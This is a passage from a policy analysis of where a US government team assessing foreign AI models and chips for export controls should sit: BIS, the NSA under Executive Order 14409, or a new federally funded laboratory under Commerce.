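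The most relevant existing committee is the one on emerging technology, whose members look five and ten years ahead and all need a Top Secret clearance or the Energy Department's equivalent for the classified work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee Charter* (2026) allows up to 50 unpaid members and puts the annual cost at $27,498, which covers about a third of one employee's time. This expert advice is cheap, but a committee that may go 120 days between meetings can't keep up with a field in which new models appear every few weeks. The bureau cancelled all seven committee meetings scheduled for October to December 2025, most of which fell during a government shutdown.

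The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has more money than it used to, though less than it asked for. *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requested $303 million, and Congress provided $235 million, according to the trade lawyer Torres (2026). The request for fiscal 2027 is almost twice that. Kessler (2026) gave the House Foreign Affairs Committee the enforcement figures below in *FY27 BIS Budget*.

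| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total BIS budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

The overseas presence has grown from a low base. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, although the later figure may include other kinds of staff.

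The 2027 request would add 370 enforcement positions but only 38 for engineers and technical experts. Those 38 would spend at least part of their time on licence determinations and testimony in criminal cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. The request alone would therefore not create a group that studies foreign technology full time.

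BIS also has to replace the people it has lost. In fiscal 2024 it had 585 funded positions, 52 of them vacant. The unit that writes rules and reviews licences had 218 positions, one more than in 2013, although BIS processed about 50 per cent more applications in 2023 than ten years earlier. The auditors found no long-term plan for how many people BIS needed. Since then BIS has lost 101 employees, or 19 per cent, according to a Bloomberg analysis summarized in Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth*. That implies a remaining staff of about 430. Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025) reported that the early departures included Matt Borman, the agency's longtime expert on dual-use rules.

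According to Warren's letter, the average license processing time rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) adds that new regulations have also slowed. The staff losses may not be the only cause of the licensing delays, because Kessler reportedly insists on personally examining nearly every application. Enforcement seems to have held up better. According to Kessler, penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025.

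Kessler also told the committee that enforcement officials have "more cases and leads than they can handle". This is a problem for Chung's proposal, since ten intelligence officers would produce more leads. The officers could help agents pick the best of their existing leads, but BIS may need investigators more than information.

### One question, from tip to recommendation

Suppose a Chinese company is preparing a chip that may match an American one on the control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could learn of it from an American exporter that fears losing sales. Under the procedure in the bureau's *Foreign Availability Assessments*, exporters can submit evidence that buyers can get an equivalent abroad, and an advisory committee can also request an assessment. With intelligence officers in its office, BIS might learn of the chip months earlier, from a supplier's message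 that the NSA had intercepted.

A licensing engineer would first narrow the question by asking which American chip is the right comparison, which of its properties put it on the list, and which pending applications depend on the answer. The engineer might then settle on asking whether the Chinese chip equals the American one in speed and memory, and whether its maker can produce 200,000 of them next year.

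The team would then search BIS's own export and licence records, which show some of the machines and parts that the factory has bought. BIS officials abroad could also question distributors. The intelligence officers would ask their home agencies for whatever information was still missing, and those agencies might have satellite images of a new production line or records of payments to suppliers. Embedding would probably help most at this step, because an officer at the next desk can call the people who collected the information and ask them to look again, while a BIS analyst who receives a finished report by email can't easily ask its author a follow-up question.

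The team would next make the quality comparison that the foreign-availability rules require. If it had a sample, it could test the chip. Otherwise it would have to estimate the chip's quality, which is much harder. Advisory committee members with the right clearances could then look for mistakes. One might point out that the chip is fast on paper, but its software is so poor that customers get half that speed.

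Suppose the chip is roughly equal but the maker can produce only 40,000. The team would report that the chip meets the test for quality but not for quantity, give its confidence in each finding, and recommend keeping the control and looking again in six months. The officials deciding the case, and the reviewers at Defense, Energy and State, would get the full report with any dissent. If the question arose from a live licence application, the team would have weeks to do this, because BIS has 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the president.

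### Companies, advisers and pressure from above

Companies may tell a regulator less than they would tell NIST. The American firms that know most about Chinese chipmaking are those that supply it, and BIS has been penalizing such firms. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines, agreed to a $252 million settlement over illegal shipments, and BIS imposed a $95 million penalty on Cadence, which makes chip-design software. An engineer at either firm who told BIS about a Chinese customer's progress might reveal another violation by the firm. Commerce Secretary Lutnick probably made companies more wary when he told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call, *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, 2026). *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) reports that Commerce is also engaging less with industry as it concentrates on enforcement.

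Chung is more worried that companies will suspect spy agencies of misusing their secrets. The proposed remedy is to keep companies' compliance reports away from the people who direct intelligence collection, let inspectors general check that this happens, and limit the officers' work to foreign smuggling networks. These protections are sensible, but the more company information BIS withholds from the team, the less the team gains from being at BIS. One compromise would be to let the team see licence applications, which exporters have to file anyway, but not voluntary admissions of wrongdoing.

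The industry advisers have their own interests. A company that sells a controlled chip gains if BIS concludes that a Chinese chip is just as good, because BIS may then lift the control. Under the charter, non-federal members serve as representatives, not temporary government employees. The law also exempts the committee's records and transcripts from the usual disclosure rules, so outsiders can't easily check what advice it gave. In the committee's favour, everyone knows who the members work for, and it can only advise. Officials can ask a chip company's engineer how long it takes to get a new production line working without also asking whether the control should stay.

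Political pressure is harder to deal with. Chung says Commerce's trade-promotion side regularly resists broad restrictions. An analyst may find it hard to report that a chip is dangerous when the Secretary has already promised the sale. Some former officials describe something like this in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, alleging that the department failed to act on evidence of smuggling. Warren's letter cites press reports that BIS declined to add more than 100 flagged companies to the Entity List. These are accusations from former employees and an opposition senator, but if they are true, BIS already had the evidence and did not act on it, so more analysts would not have changed the outcome.

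Officers on loan would have some protection, because their promotions depend on their own agencies. They would also bring the intelligence agencies' written standards for analysis, which a pending bill would put into law. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the bill would require the Director of National Intelligence to send the president and Congress's intelligence committees an analysis of the risks at least 90 days before Commerce grants a licence to export AI technology. Because Congress would also see the analysis, Commerce could not quietly ignore a warning in it. But the average application took less than 90 days in 2025, even with the delays Warren complains about. The bill would also create a counterintelligence office at Commerce, though counterintelligence is mainly about stopping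 foreign spies and would do little to assess foreign chips.

Chung responds that better intelligence would reduce the conflict, because BIS could restrict only the buyers that work with the Chinese military. This is plausible for smuggling cases but less persuasive when the president is deciding whether to allow sales of a whole class of chips to China, since knowing more about individual buyers doesn't settle how much computing power China should have.

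### Who would judge the models

Technical staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mostly work on goods. A BIS vacancy notice for a general engineer describes studying types of products and technical data for the risk of unwanted technology transfer. Chung's ten officers would come from teams that already work on computing power and smuggling. People with these backgrounds may be very good at tracing a shipment of servers through Malaysia but not know how to remove a Chinese model's refusals or tell whether its developer trained it on the test questions.

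Two months after Chung's article, other CNAS researchers (Egan, Michaels and Withers) recommended in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* that CAISI become the federal government's centre of technical AI expertise. The two proposals put the expertise in different places but are compatible, since Chung also wants the intelligence officers to work with CAISI. Instead of building a second testing laboratory, BIS would need a few people who could read a CAISI evaluation critically, see whether it answered the legal question, and ask for another test if it didn't.

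CAISI could lend staff to BIS on the same terms as the CIA or the NSA, but it is so small that losing even three people would slow the testing BIS wanted to use.

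## The case for classified assessment by the security agencies

Chung would borrow about ten intelligence officers for BIS. A third proposal would leave such officers in their own agencies and give those agencies the whole job of tracking foreign AI. The NSA would probably lead, since it intercepts foreign communications and protects the military's networks. The first argument for this proposal is that spies might learn about private Chinese models, which CAISI can't test.

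### What the NSA could add

If Moonshot AI trained a model much stronger than Kimi K3 and kept it private, CAISI would probably hear of it when everyone else did. The NSA might intercept an email about the training run months earlier, or learn from a supplier's messages how many chips the company had rented. Outsiders can't tell how much of this the agencies already collect, but the AI Action Plan's instruction to prioritize foreign AI projects suggests that the White House wanted more in 2025.

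NSA staff also attack and defend real computer networks, which helps them judge how dangerous a model's hacking skills are. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), citing *The New York Times*, reports that the agency has been testing Anthropic's Mythos on the defences of US military networks and studying how well it finds weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Civilian testers mostly have simulations, and in the Kimi K3 assessment, CAISI (2026) and its British partner acknowledged that their simulated company network had no active defenders. An NSA evaluator could say more about how Kimi K3 would perform against an actively defended network.

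*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team top models (probe them for dangerous abilities and flaws). That claim is too strong, given CAISI's testing record. The NSA's advantage is in hacking and secret intelligence, which don't make it especially good at judging a model's general ability.

Secrecy also has practical uses. If a Chinese chip factory learned that Washington expected it to make exactly 40,000 chips next year, its managers would start looking for the source of that figure. A developer that obtained the government's test questions could train its next model on them. And if buyers learned that officials were about to tighten a control, they could stock up first.

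A secret test is hard to use on a foreign model that is available only online, because the developer can read the questions. The NSA could safely ask a Chinese model classified questions only after downloading it to its own machines. For a closed Chinese model, it would need unclassified questions or evidence from spying.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump gave the security agencies the lead on part of this work on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes three officials jointly responsible for the testing:

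- the Treasury Secretary;
- the Secretary of Defense (the "Secretary of War" in the order), acting through the director of the NSA;
- the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure.

They must consult several others, including the Commerce Secretary, who acts through the director of NIST. The order doesn't mention BIS.

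The three had 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process", secret tests of how well AI models can hack, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting CISA, the president's science adviser, the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House) and, where appropriate, other Defense officials.

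The other task was to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The public may wait longer than 30 days because the partners get the model first. Nothing in that section of the order authorizes a compulsory licence for new models, as the order itself states. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump worried that this would stifle innovation.

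Treasury also leads a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that Treasury understands threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead the government's response to AI risks in general.

The order's definition of a covered frontier model is close to circular. A model is covered if the NSA's director determines that it has passed a threshold on tests that outsiders can't see. A month after the signing, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order left the term undefined. A White House official said the framework was complete by the August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the White House didn't publish it. People briefed on the framework told Axios that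 it describes a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It doesn't clearly define the last two conditions.

### Whether the order reaches foreign models

The testing clause covers "AI models" regardless of nationality, so the NSA could download a Chinese model, run the classified tests on it and declare it covered. The label would have little effect, because the order attaches early access and the choice of partners to it. Both need the developer's cooperation, and Moonshot AI, for example, isn't going to give the NSA 30 days of access to an unreleased model.

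The framework narrows the programme further by leaving out open-weight models, which include Kimi K3 and other leading Chinese systems. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a public-affairs firm, said the framework was never going to be the right tool for these models. The Daily Signal reported that officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering adding open-weight models. The change would matter mainly to American developers of such models, since the NSA can already download and test them without permission.

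The order lets the NSA assess foreign models but doesn't require it to, and in practice the early review is for American companies. The order covers only hacking, while a team advising on export controls would also need to know about chips, computing power and other dangerous abilities. To learn about those, the NSA would have to rely on its ordinary intelligence powers.

The review could still help the team indirectly, since the NSA would see, during its 30 days of access, some of the unreleased American models that a full measure of the capability gap has to include. The order calls for rules on confidentiality and on how the government may use what it gets. Those rules are in the unpublished framework, so it is not known whether they let the NSA tell BIS about a model. It is also unclear whether CAISI's agreements allow it to share such information with BIS.

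### The halt on CAISI's publications

On 9 June, a week after the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government carried out the order. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among them, according to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The newspaper expected CAISI to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda, which didn't address the complaint.

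Senator Budd objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help outside researchers and that CAISI had played a leading role in showing the public how Chinese models compare with American ones. Its work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models, for instance, let businesses avoid unsafe products. Budd praised the NSA's expertise and accepted some limits on publication, but asked the White House to allow it "to the extent possible".

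Budd also read the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments, which would give the head of an intelligence agency control over what the rest of the field learns from the classified tests. One sentence of the order calls for sharing the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the next gives "such a determination" to the director. That phrase could mean the decision to share or, as Defense One read it, the decision about which models are covered.

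The halt was narrower or shorter than the first reports suggested. CAISI published its assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, six weeks after the *Journal*'s story, and updated it on 12 August. NIST later added an entry on GLM-5.3 to its list. Either the instruction never covered hacking tests of Chinese models, or officials had relaxed it for those tests by late July. The halt may have lasted longer for other subjects, since Khanna was still complaining on 13 August that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing on Chinese propaganda and censorship.

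The episode weakens the argument that the team should be at NIST because a civilian agency can normally publish its work. In this case, the White House blocked publication with an instruction that officials never made public.

### Secrecy against a shared baseline

Publication lets everyone work from the same evidence. Outsiders can rerun CAISI's public tests, and a chip exporter can point out that one of them used the wrong settings. Publication also helps allies, which matters because Europe and Japan make many of the machines that Chinese chip factories want. An American official can show a Dutch minister secret evidence, but the minister can't easily show it to the Dutch company that would lose the sale.

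Secret findings get fewer such checks. The NSA's analysts can review each other's work, but they may share a mistaken assumption about, say, how a Chinese developer trained its model. Secrecy also hides the rules from outsiders. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) listed researchers, policymakers, allies and companies outside the process among those who would not know how the government meant to apply the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to release it publicly "baffling" in Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. In Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, critics warned that the government might be quietly choosing who gets a head start.

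The value of classifying an assessment depends largely on what the government would be hiding. Once a Chinese developer has released a model for download, keeping its test scores secret protects very little, since the developer knows roughly how good the model is and anyone else can test it. The test questions are worth protecting, and so is anything that reveals an informant or an intercepted message. Intelligence about an unreleased model usually needs the same protection, because disclosing that Washington knows about the model may expose the source.

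The government already splits some of its findings in this way. A November report on Chinese models from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) has public findings and a classified annex. In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI publicly said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had used distillation to copy American models, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Security agencies can evidently publish findings, but they choose when to do so, and a public that sees only the alarming ones may misjudge how strong Chinese AI is.

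A fixed deadline would leave the government less room to choose which assessments to publish. CNAS, Chung's think tank, has asked Commerce to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major model release, according to a Chinese-language version of its report in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). That may be too short for a careful test, since CAISI took seven days to assess Kimi K3 and still called the result preliminary. A deadline of two or three weeks would have much the same benefit, because people would still notice a missing assessment.

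### The documents the government withheld

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text of the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued for it on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's case that the executive branch is deciding which companies can release their products, and which customers get them, with no oversight from Congress or the public. The administration would answer that the programme is voluntary, and the order does forbid compulsory licensing under its testing section. But a developer that saw BIS cut off Anthropic's foreign customers ten days after the order might not feel free to refuse.

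The government's first response, in September, was 132 pages of records, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described as revealing the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October the government refused to release anything more, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through the government's index of them:

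- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the protection of internal deliberations and legal advice.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, is the record the government offered on the framework's legal authority. It withheld this one as internal deliberation and legal advice.
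- The other 28 records are messages telling AI developers which trusted partners could have a model early. The government said that the names came from confidential customer lists.

The claim about customer lists is easy to accept, since no company wants its rivals to have one, but the claim about the framework is harder to judge. The government warns in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", yet officials had reviewed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and several smaller companies. The classified tests are also separate from the rules for taking part. A short document could still contain a threshold that would help an adversary. The government could black out that line and release the rest, but it says it can't separate any part for release. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these arguments by early November.

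An export-control team inside the NSA would probably handle its own methods the same way. BIS would still have to publish its general rules, but companies might never learn what evidence a threshold was based on.

### What the laboratories said about encryption

Events in December 2026 showed that companies will give the government some information only in private. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies hadn't broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The conversations began in the summer and stayed secret for months.

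In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed part of this. Researchers at the two companies, working separately with unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's newer standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies said the public faced no immediate threat. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies won't publish their methods.

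Accounts differ on what the government asked for in return. VandeHei writes that the administration asked the companies to pause this research, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal it, and that it's unclear whether all of them complied. VandeHei also writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. Barrett (2026) reports in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency denies slowing AI and has disputed the reports of a requested pause.

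Secrecy made sense here, at least for a time. A detailed paper would have helped attackers before banks and governments could change their systems, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish changing their own until the first half of 2027. An official deciding whether foreigners should have access to these models would also want to know about the discovery, and no published test would have revealed it. But partial disclosure caused confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their statements.

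The NSA advised everyone to change systems on 2 December, sooner than the companies had anticipated. This counts in its favour, because the agency breaks foreign codes and benefits when other countries use weak ones, so one might expect it to keep such weaknesses to itself.

The case is weaker evidence for choosing the NSA over NIST. The companies told CAISI too, so they were willing to trust a civilian office with the same secret. They were also describing their own research, and no similar arrangement exists with a developer in Beijing, so the NSA would have to find out about a Chinese discovery by spying.

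### Staff, interests and the route to a licence decision

The security agencies have more people than CAISI, but some have lost staff and leaders. The Brennan Center says that the Trump administration cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials, and that the White House wants to cut another $700 million from its budget. The NSA escaped large cuts but lost leaders in 2025 in what the center calls a politically motivated purge. The order provides no new money for the testing. The Congressional Research Service also warns that collecting sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems would give hackers an attractive target.

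The NSA also uses American models in its own operations, so it has a stake in decisions about them. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an August conference, according to Defense One. Parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the June dispute over export controls. That stake doesn't give the agency a reason to distort its findings about Chinese models.

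Secret findings would have one good route into licensing, through the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and already reviews licence applications. But because BIS's system is unclassified, a BIS officer would have to read the NSA's report elsewhere and couldn't copy its reasons into the file. If BIS refused the licence, the exporter would learn very little about why. The exporter might know that the Chinese chip in the report has poor software and that customers are returning it, but it couldn't correct a report it wasn't allowed to see.

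## The case for a new federally funded laboratory

The fourth proposal would put the team outside the civil service. A university or nonprofit would run the team's laboratory as a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), with Commerce as its sponsor.

The government began using these centers during the Second World War, and Los Alamos, where scientists developed the atomic bomb, is still one. In the Congressional Research Service report *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, Gallo (2026) counts 41 centers, sponsored by 12 agencies, as of February 2026. The centers did more than $31 billion of federally funded research in fiscal 2024.

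The sponsoring agency sets the goals and provides most of the money, but a contractor employs the staff. An engineer at Lincoln Laboratory, for instance, works for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so many federal limits on pay and hiring don't apply. The center also gets access to sensitive government and company data that an ordinary contractor wouldn't see. In return, it must avoid conflicts of interest, disclose its affairs to its sponsor, and not use its access to compete with private firms. Agreements last up to five years but can be renewed, and the RAND Corporation has run a center for the Air Force since 1946.

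### The National AI Laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new federally funded research and development center under the Department of Commerce. The Federation, a policy research group, says that nearly two fifths of the AI Action Plan's recommendations involve Commerce and argues that no existing institution has the staff to carry them out. The laboratory would study how to measure AI models, develop standards, look for security risks, and give technical support on trade and export policy.

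For export controls, the laboratory would judge whether AI models or hardware "provide capabilities that might warrant export controls". This mostly concerns how dangerous an item is, not whether China already has an equivalent. But the laboratory would also regularly test foreign models and assess the state of international competition, so it could help answer both questions. The Federation says little about how the laboratory's findings would reach BIS.

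The Federation proposes two possible sizes for the laboratory. The smaller is a prototype with dozens of researchers and support staff, costing a few tens of millions of dollars a year. That is roughly the scale of NIST's only existing FFRDC, a cybersecurity center run by the nonprofit MITRE, which spent $23.6 million in federal research money in fiscal 2024. The Federation compares the full laboratory to the Software Engineering Institute, a Defense Department FFRDC at Carnegie Mellon University with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

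Training an industry-scale model from scratch can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, but the laboratory could avoid this by testing models that others have trained. The Federation still expects the computing to cost millions of dollars a year.

### Whom the laboratory could hire

According to the Federation, new PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the maximum pay for most government workers, and senior researchers receive at least five times that maximum. An FFRDC could exceed the government limit, but only with money from Congress. The Software Engineering Institute's budget is about $186,000 per employee, which must cover computers and offices as well as salaries. A laboratory with the same budget that tried to match industry pay would have far fewer than 700 people.

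The Federation therefore argues that an FFRDC could also attract senior researchers by letting them choose their own questions and publish the answers. It points out that many have looked for university jobs at much lower pay for that freedom. The argument is plausible for research on how models work but less convincing for export controls, because a researcher who came for the freedom to publish may not want to spend a month on a confidential licence application.

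In its 2025 advice to the White House on the AI Action Plan, the Institute for Progress (IFP) instead called NIST's AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, the "natural home" for a team that would assess American and foreign models and advise on the technical parameters of export controls. The team would use information such as unreleased model weights and foreign chip specifications. IFP cited NIST's flexible hiring powers, high pay by government standards and good relations with industry. It also warned that NIST's mission isn't national security, so the White House would have to ask for this work directly.

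The two groups may both be right about pay, because NIST can pay more than most agencies and still pay much less than an AI company. It is harder to say how many industry-level researchers the job needs. Ten excellent engineers might be enough to test a few Chinese models a month, but not to develop a new science of AI measurement.

### The legal tests

Commerce would have to meet the conditions in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's rules for buying goods and services. The Department of Commerce's *Class Deviation from the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025) adopted a shortened version of those rules in December 2025. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes the new texts as interim until the government completes formal rulemaking. Under the section on FFRDCs in *FAR Overhaul*, Commerce must, among other things:

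- verify that existing sources can't effectively meet the need;
- make sure the government has enough expertise to evaluate the laboratory's work objectively;
- define the mission clearly enough to separate the laboratory's work from what other contractors should do;
- control costs and keep funding reasonably steady;
- choose an operator that is independent, or a separate unit of a larger organization, and free of conflicts of interest;
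- publish a notice at least 90 days before the contract action, notify the White House science office, and get the Commerce Secretary's approval.

The Federation describes an older procedure that required at least three notices over 90 days. The new text requires only one notice, or none if Congress orders the laboratory by law.

The Federation argues that, among existing sources, the Software Engineering Institute serves the military, MITRE's center covers only cybersecurity, and the Energy Department's laboratories mainly use AI for scientific discovery. But the regulation lets an agency place work with another agency's FFRDC if the sponsor permits it and the private sector can't do the work. Commerce could ask an Energy laboratory to test a Chinese chip without founding a new laboratory. Some of Energy's laboratories already handle nuclear secrets, and the department reviews export licence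 applications.

The Energy Department's laboratories are also getting a larger role in AI. UIDP, a group that promotes partnerships between universities and industry, reports that the Genesis Mission, a presidential programme for AI in science, aims to use all 17 to provide high-performance computing and AI tools. Commerce would have a stronger case for a new laboratory if it had asked the existing ones for help and they had refused or done the work badly.

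The Federation expects CAISI to provide the expertise for supervision, but a CAISI strong enough to judge the laboratory's work could perhaps do more of that work itself. Supervision takes fewer people, so an office of about 30 might manage it. However, the laboratory would recruit from the same small group of specialists and could pay them more. If CAISI's best evaluators moved there, Commerce might no longer be able to tell whether the laboratory's reports were any good.

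### Delay and oversight

The Federation says recent FFRDCs have taken about 18 months to set up. NIST published its first notice for the cybersecurity center on 22 April 2013 and awarded MITRE the contract on 24 September 2014, 17 months later. If Commerce published its first notice in December 2026 and moved at the same speed, it would award the contract in about May 2028. The shorter notice procedure would save some paperwork but probably little time, since the notice period is only three months.

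Even then, the operator might have to hire staff and get them security clearances, and Chinese developers would have released many new models by that point. This delay is a serious objection to relying on the laboratory for today's decisions, but a weaker one if the United States expects to control AI exports for another decade.

Commerce would also have to decide how closely to supervise the laboratory, a decision the Energy Department has found difficult with its own laboratories. Gallo recounts that two hard drives went missing at Los Alamos in 2000, and that mishandled classified data and a laser accident closed Los Alamos for seven months in 2004, at a cost of $370 million. If the new laboratory held American companies' unreleased models, one such lapse could end the companies' cooperation.

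Yet close supervision can remove the flexibility that justifies an FFRDC. In 2013, the Heritage Foundation, the Center for American Progress and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, three think tanks that seldom all agree, complained that Energy officials were approving and double-checking decisions that belonged to laboratory managers. Commerce has less experience with FFRDCs than Energy does, and its only one spends less than a fifth of what the Software Engineering Institute does.

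### Mission creep

An FFRDC can drift into work it wasn't created to do, especially when other agencies offer to pay for it. The National AI Laboratory would start with a broad mission. Besides export controls, the Federation wants it to help with international standards, federal purchasing guidelines, workforce training, trade negotiations and export promotion. The same laboratory might both help American companies sell chips abroad and advise on whether to block those sales.

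Congress limits how much staff time the Defense Department can buy from its own FFRDCs, partly to keep them focused. According to Gallo, defense officials told GAO that demand far exceeds the limit and that some work has to wait until later years. A similar limit would work less well for licence applications, which have a 90-day deadline, than for long-term research. Commerce could instead reserve a fixed number of the laboratory's engineers for export-control questions.

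### Access to intelligence and to the decision

An FFRDC's special access doesn't give it a right to all government secrets. Commerce could share its own records, but the NSA would still decide who could read intercepted messages. The Federation says much of the laboratory's work needs no classified information, though some staff may need clearances, for example to check whether a model could leak secrets. That claim is reasonable for tests of downloadable models, but less so for forecasts of Chinese chip production.

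The NSA cannot solve this by sponsoring the laboratory itself, because it belongs to the Defense Department, and Congress has used the defence spending bill every year since 1993 to prohibit that department from establishing new FFRDCs. The regulation does allow agencies to sponsor a laboratory jointly if one of them takes the lead. Treasury, Veterans Affairs and the Social Security Administration already share a center. Commerce could share the new laboratory with Energy, which has its own cleared staff.

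The laboratory would also be further from export-control decisions than a team inside BIS. As the Federation describes the process, federal officials would request work and units within Commerce would approve it. That could take too long for a licensing officer who needs an answer in two weeks. A standing agreement could let BIS send urgent questions directly. The Federation also recommends frequent staff exchanges, which would help the engineers learn what BIS needs to know.

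Employing the researchers through a university might protect them from political pressure. The White House reportedly had CAISI's director removed in April, but it would not be able to directly dismiss a university's engineer. It could still cut the laboratory's funding or decline to renew its agreement, and officials could ignore its findings.

### Enlarging CAISI, or creating a foundation or competition office

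The money for the prototype would probably achieve more, and sooner, at CAISI. An extra $30 million a year would triple CAISI's budget, and it already has tests, staff and agreements with developers. The Federation objects that federal hiring and funding rules would still slow recruitment and limit pay, but Congress could loosen those rules. If Congress won't give CAISI more than the $20 million a year in the House Science Committee's bill, it seems unlikely to pay $130 million for a separate laboratory.

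Another bill would create a nonprofit foundation to support NIST with private and charitable money, as similar foundations do for the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Senator Chris Coons' office announced the bill's reintroduction in April 2025 in *Senator Coons, colleagues introduce bipartisan, bicameral bill to create foundation* (2025). NIST could transfer between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year to the foundation, according to PolicyRisk's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act*. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act of 2025*, lists no action in the House after introduction.

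The Federation thinks such a foundation could run fellowships and bring in partners but couldn't sustain a large technical staff. It would also be an awkward source of money for export-control work, because the most likely donors include chip makers and AI companies with a direct interest in what the government restricts.

Senators Warner, Bennet and Sasse proposed a standing Office of Global Competition Analysis to compare American technology with that of other countries, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Bennet, Sasse Unveil Legislation to Strengthen U.S. Technology Competitiveness* (2022). Bennet, Warner and Senator Young tried again in June 2023. In the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Strengthen U.S. Technology Competitiveness* (2023), Young said no single federal agency was evaluating American leadership in critical technologies.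 MeriTalk reported that Bennet wanted the office to use both classified and commercial information, which an export-control team would also need.

The office could help the president decide which technologies deserve attention, and it might persuade agencies to share data that they now keep apart. But someone else would probably have to test the models and chips, and a report that America leads China in semiconductors wouldn't be enough to decide a particular licence application. The 2023 bill went no further than the Senate Commerce Committee, according to Congress Docket, and appears to have no successor in the current Congress.

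### Progress by late 2026

Commerce does not appear to have announced any plan for the National AI Laboratory. NIST has mostly used existing centers and other kinds of agreement for new work. In August, NIST (2026) said it would carry out two Genesis Mission efforts through its centers for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the agency had introduced a platform in July that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. The platform slightly weakens the argument that Commerce needs a new laboratory to measure AI.

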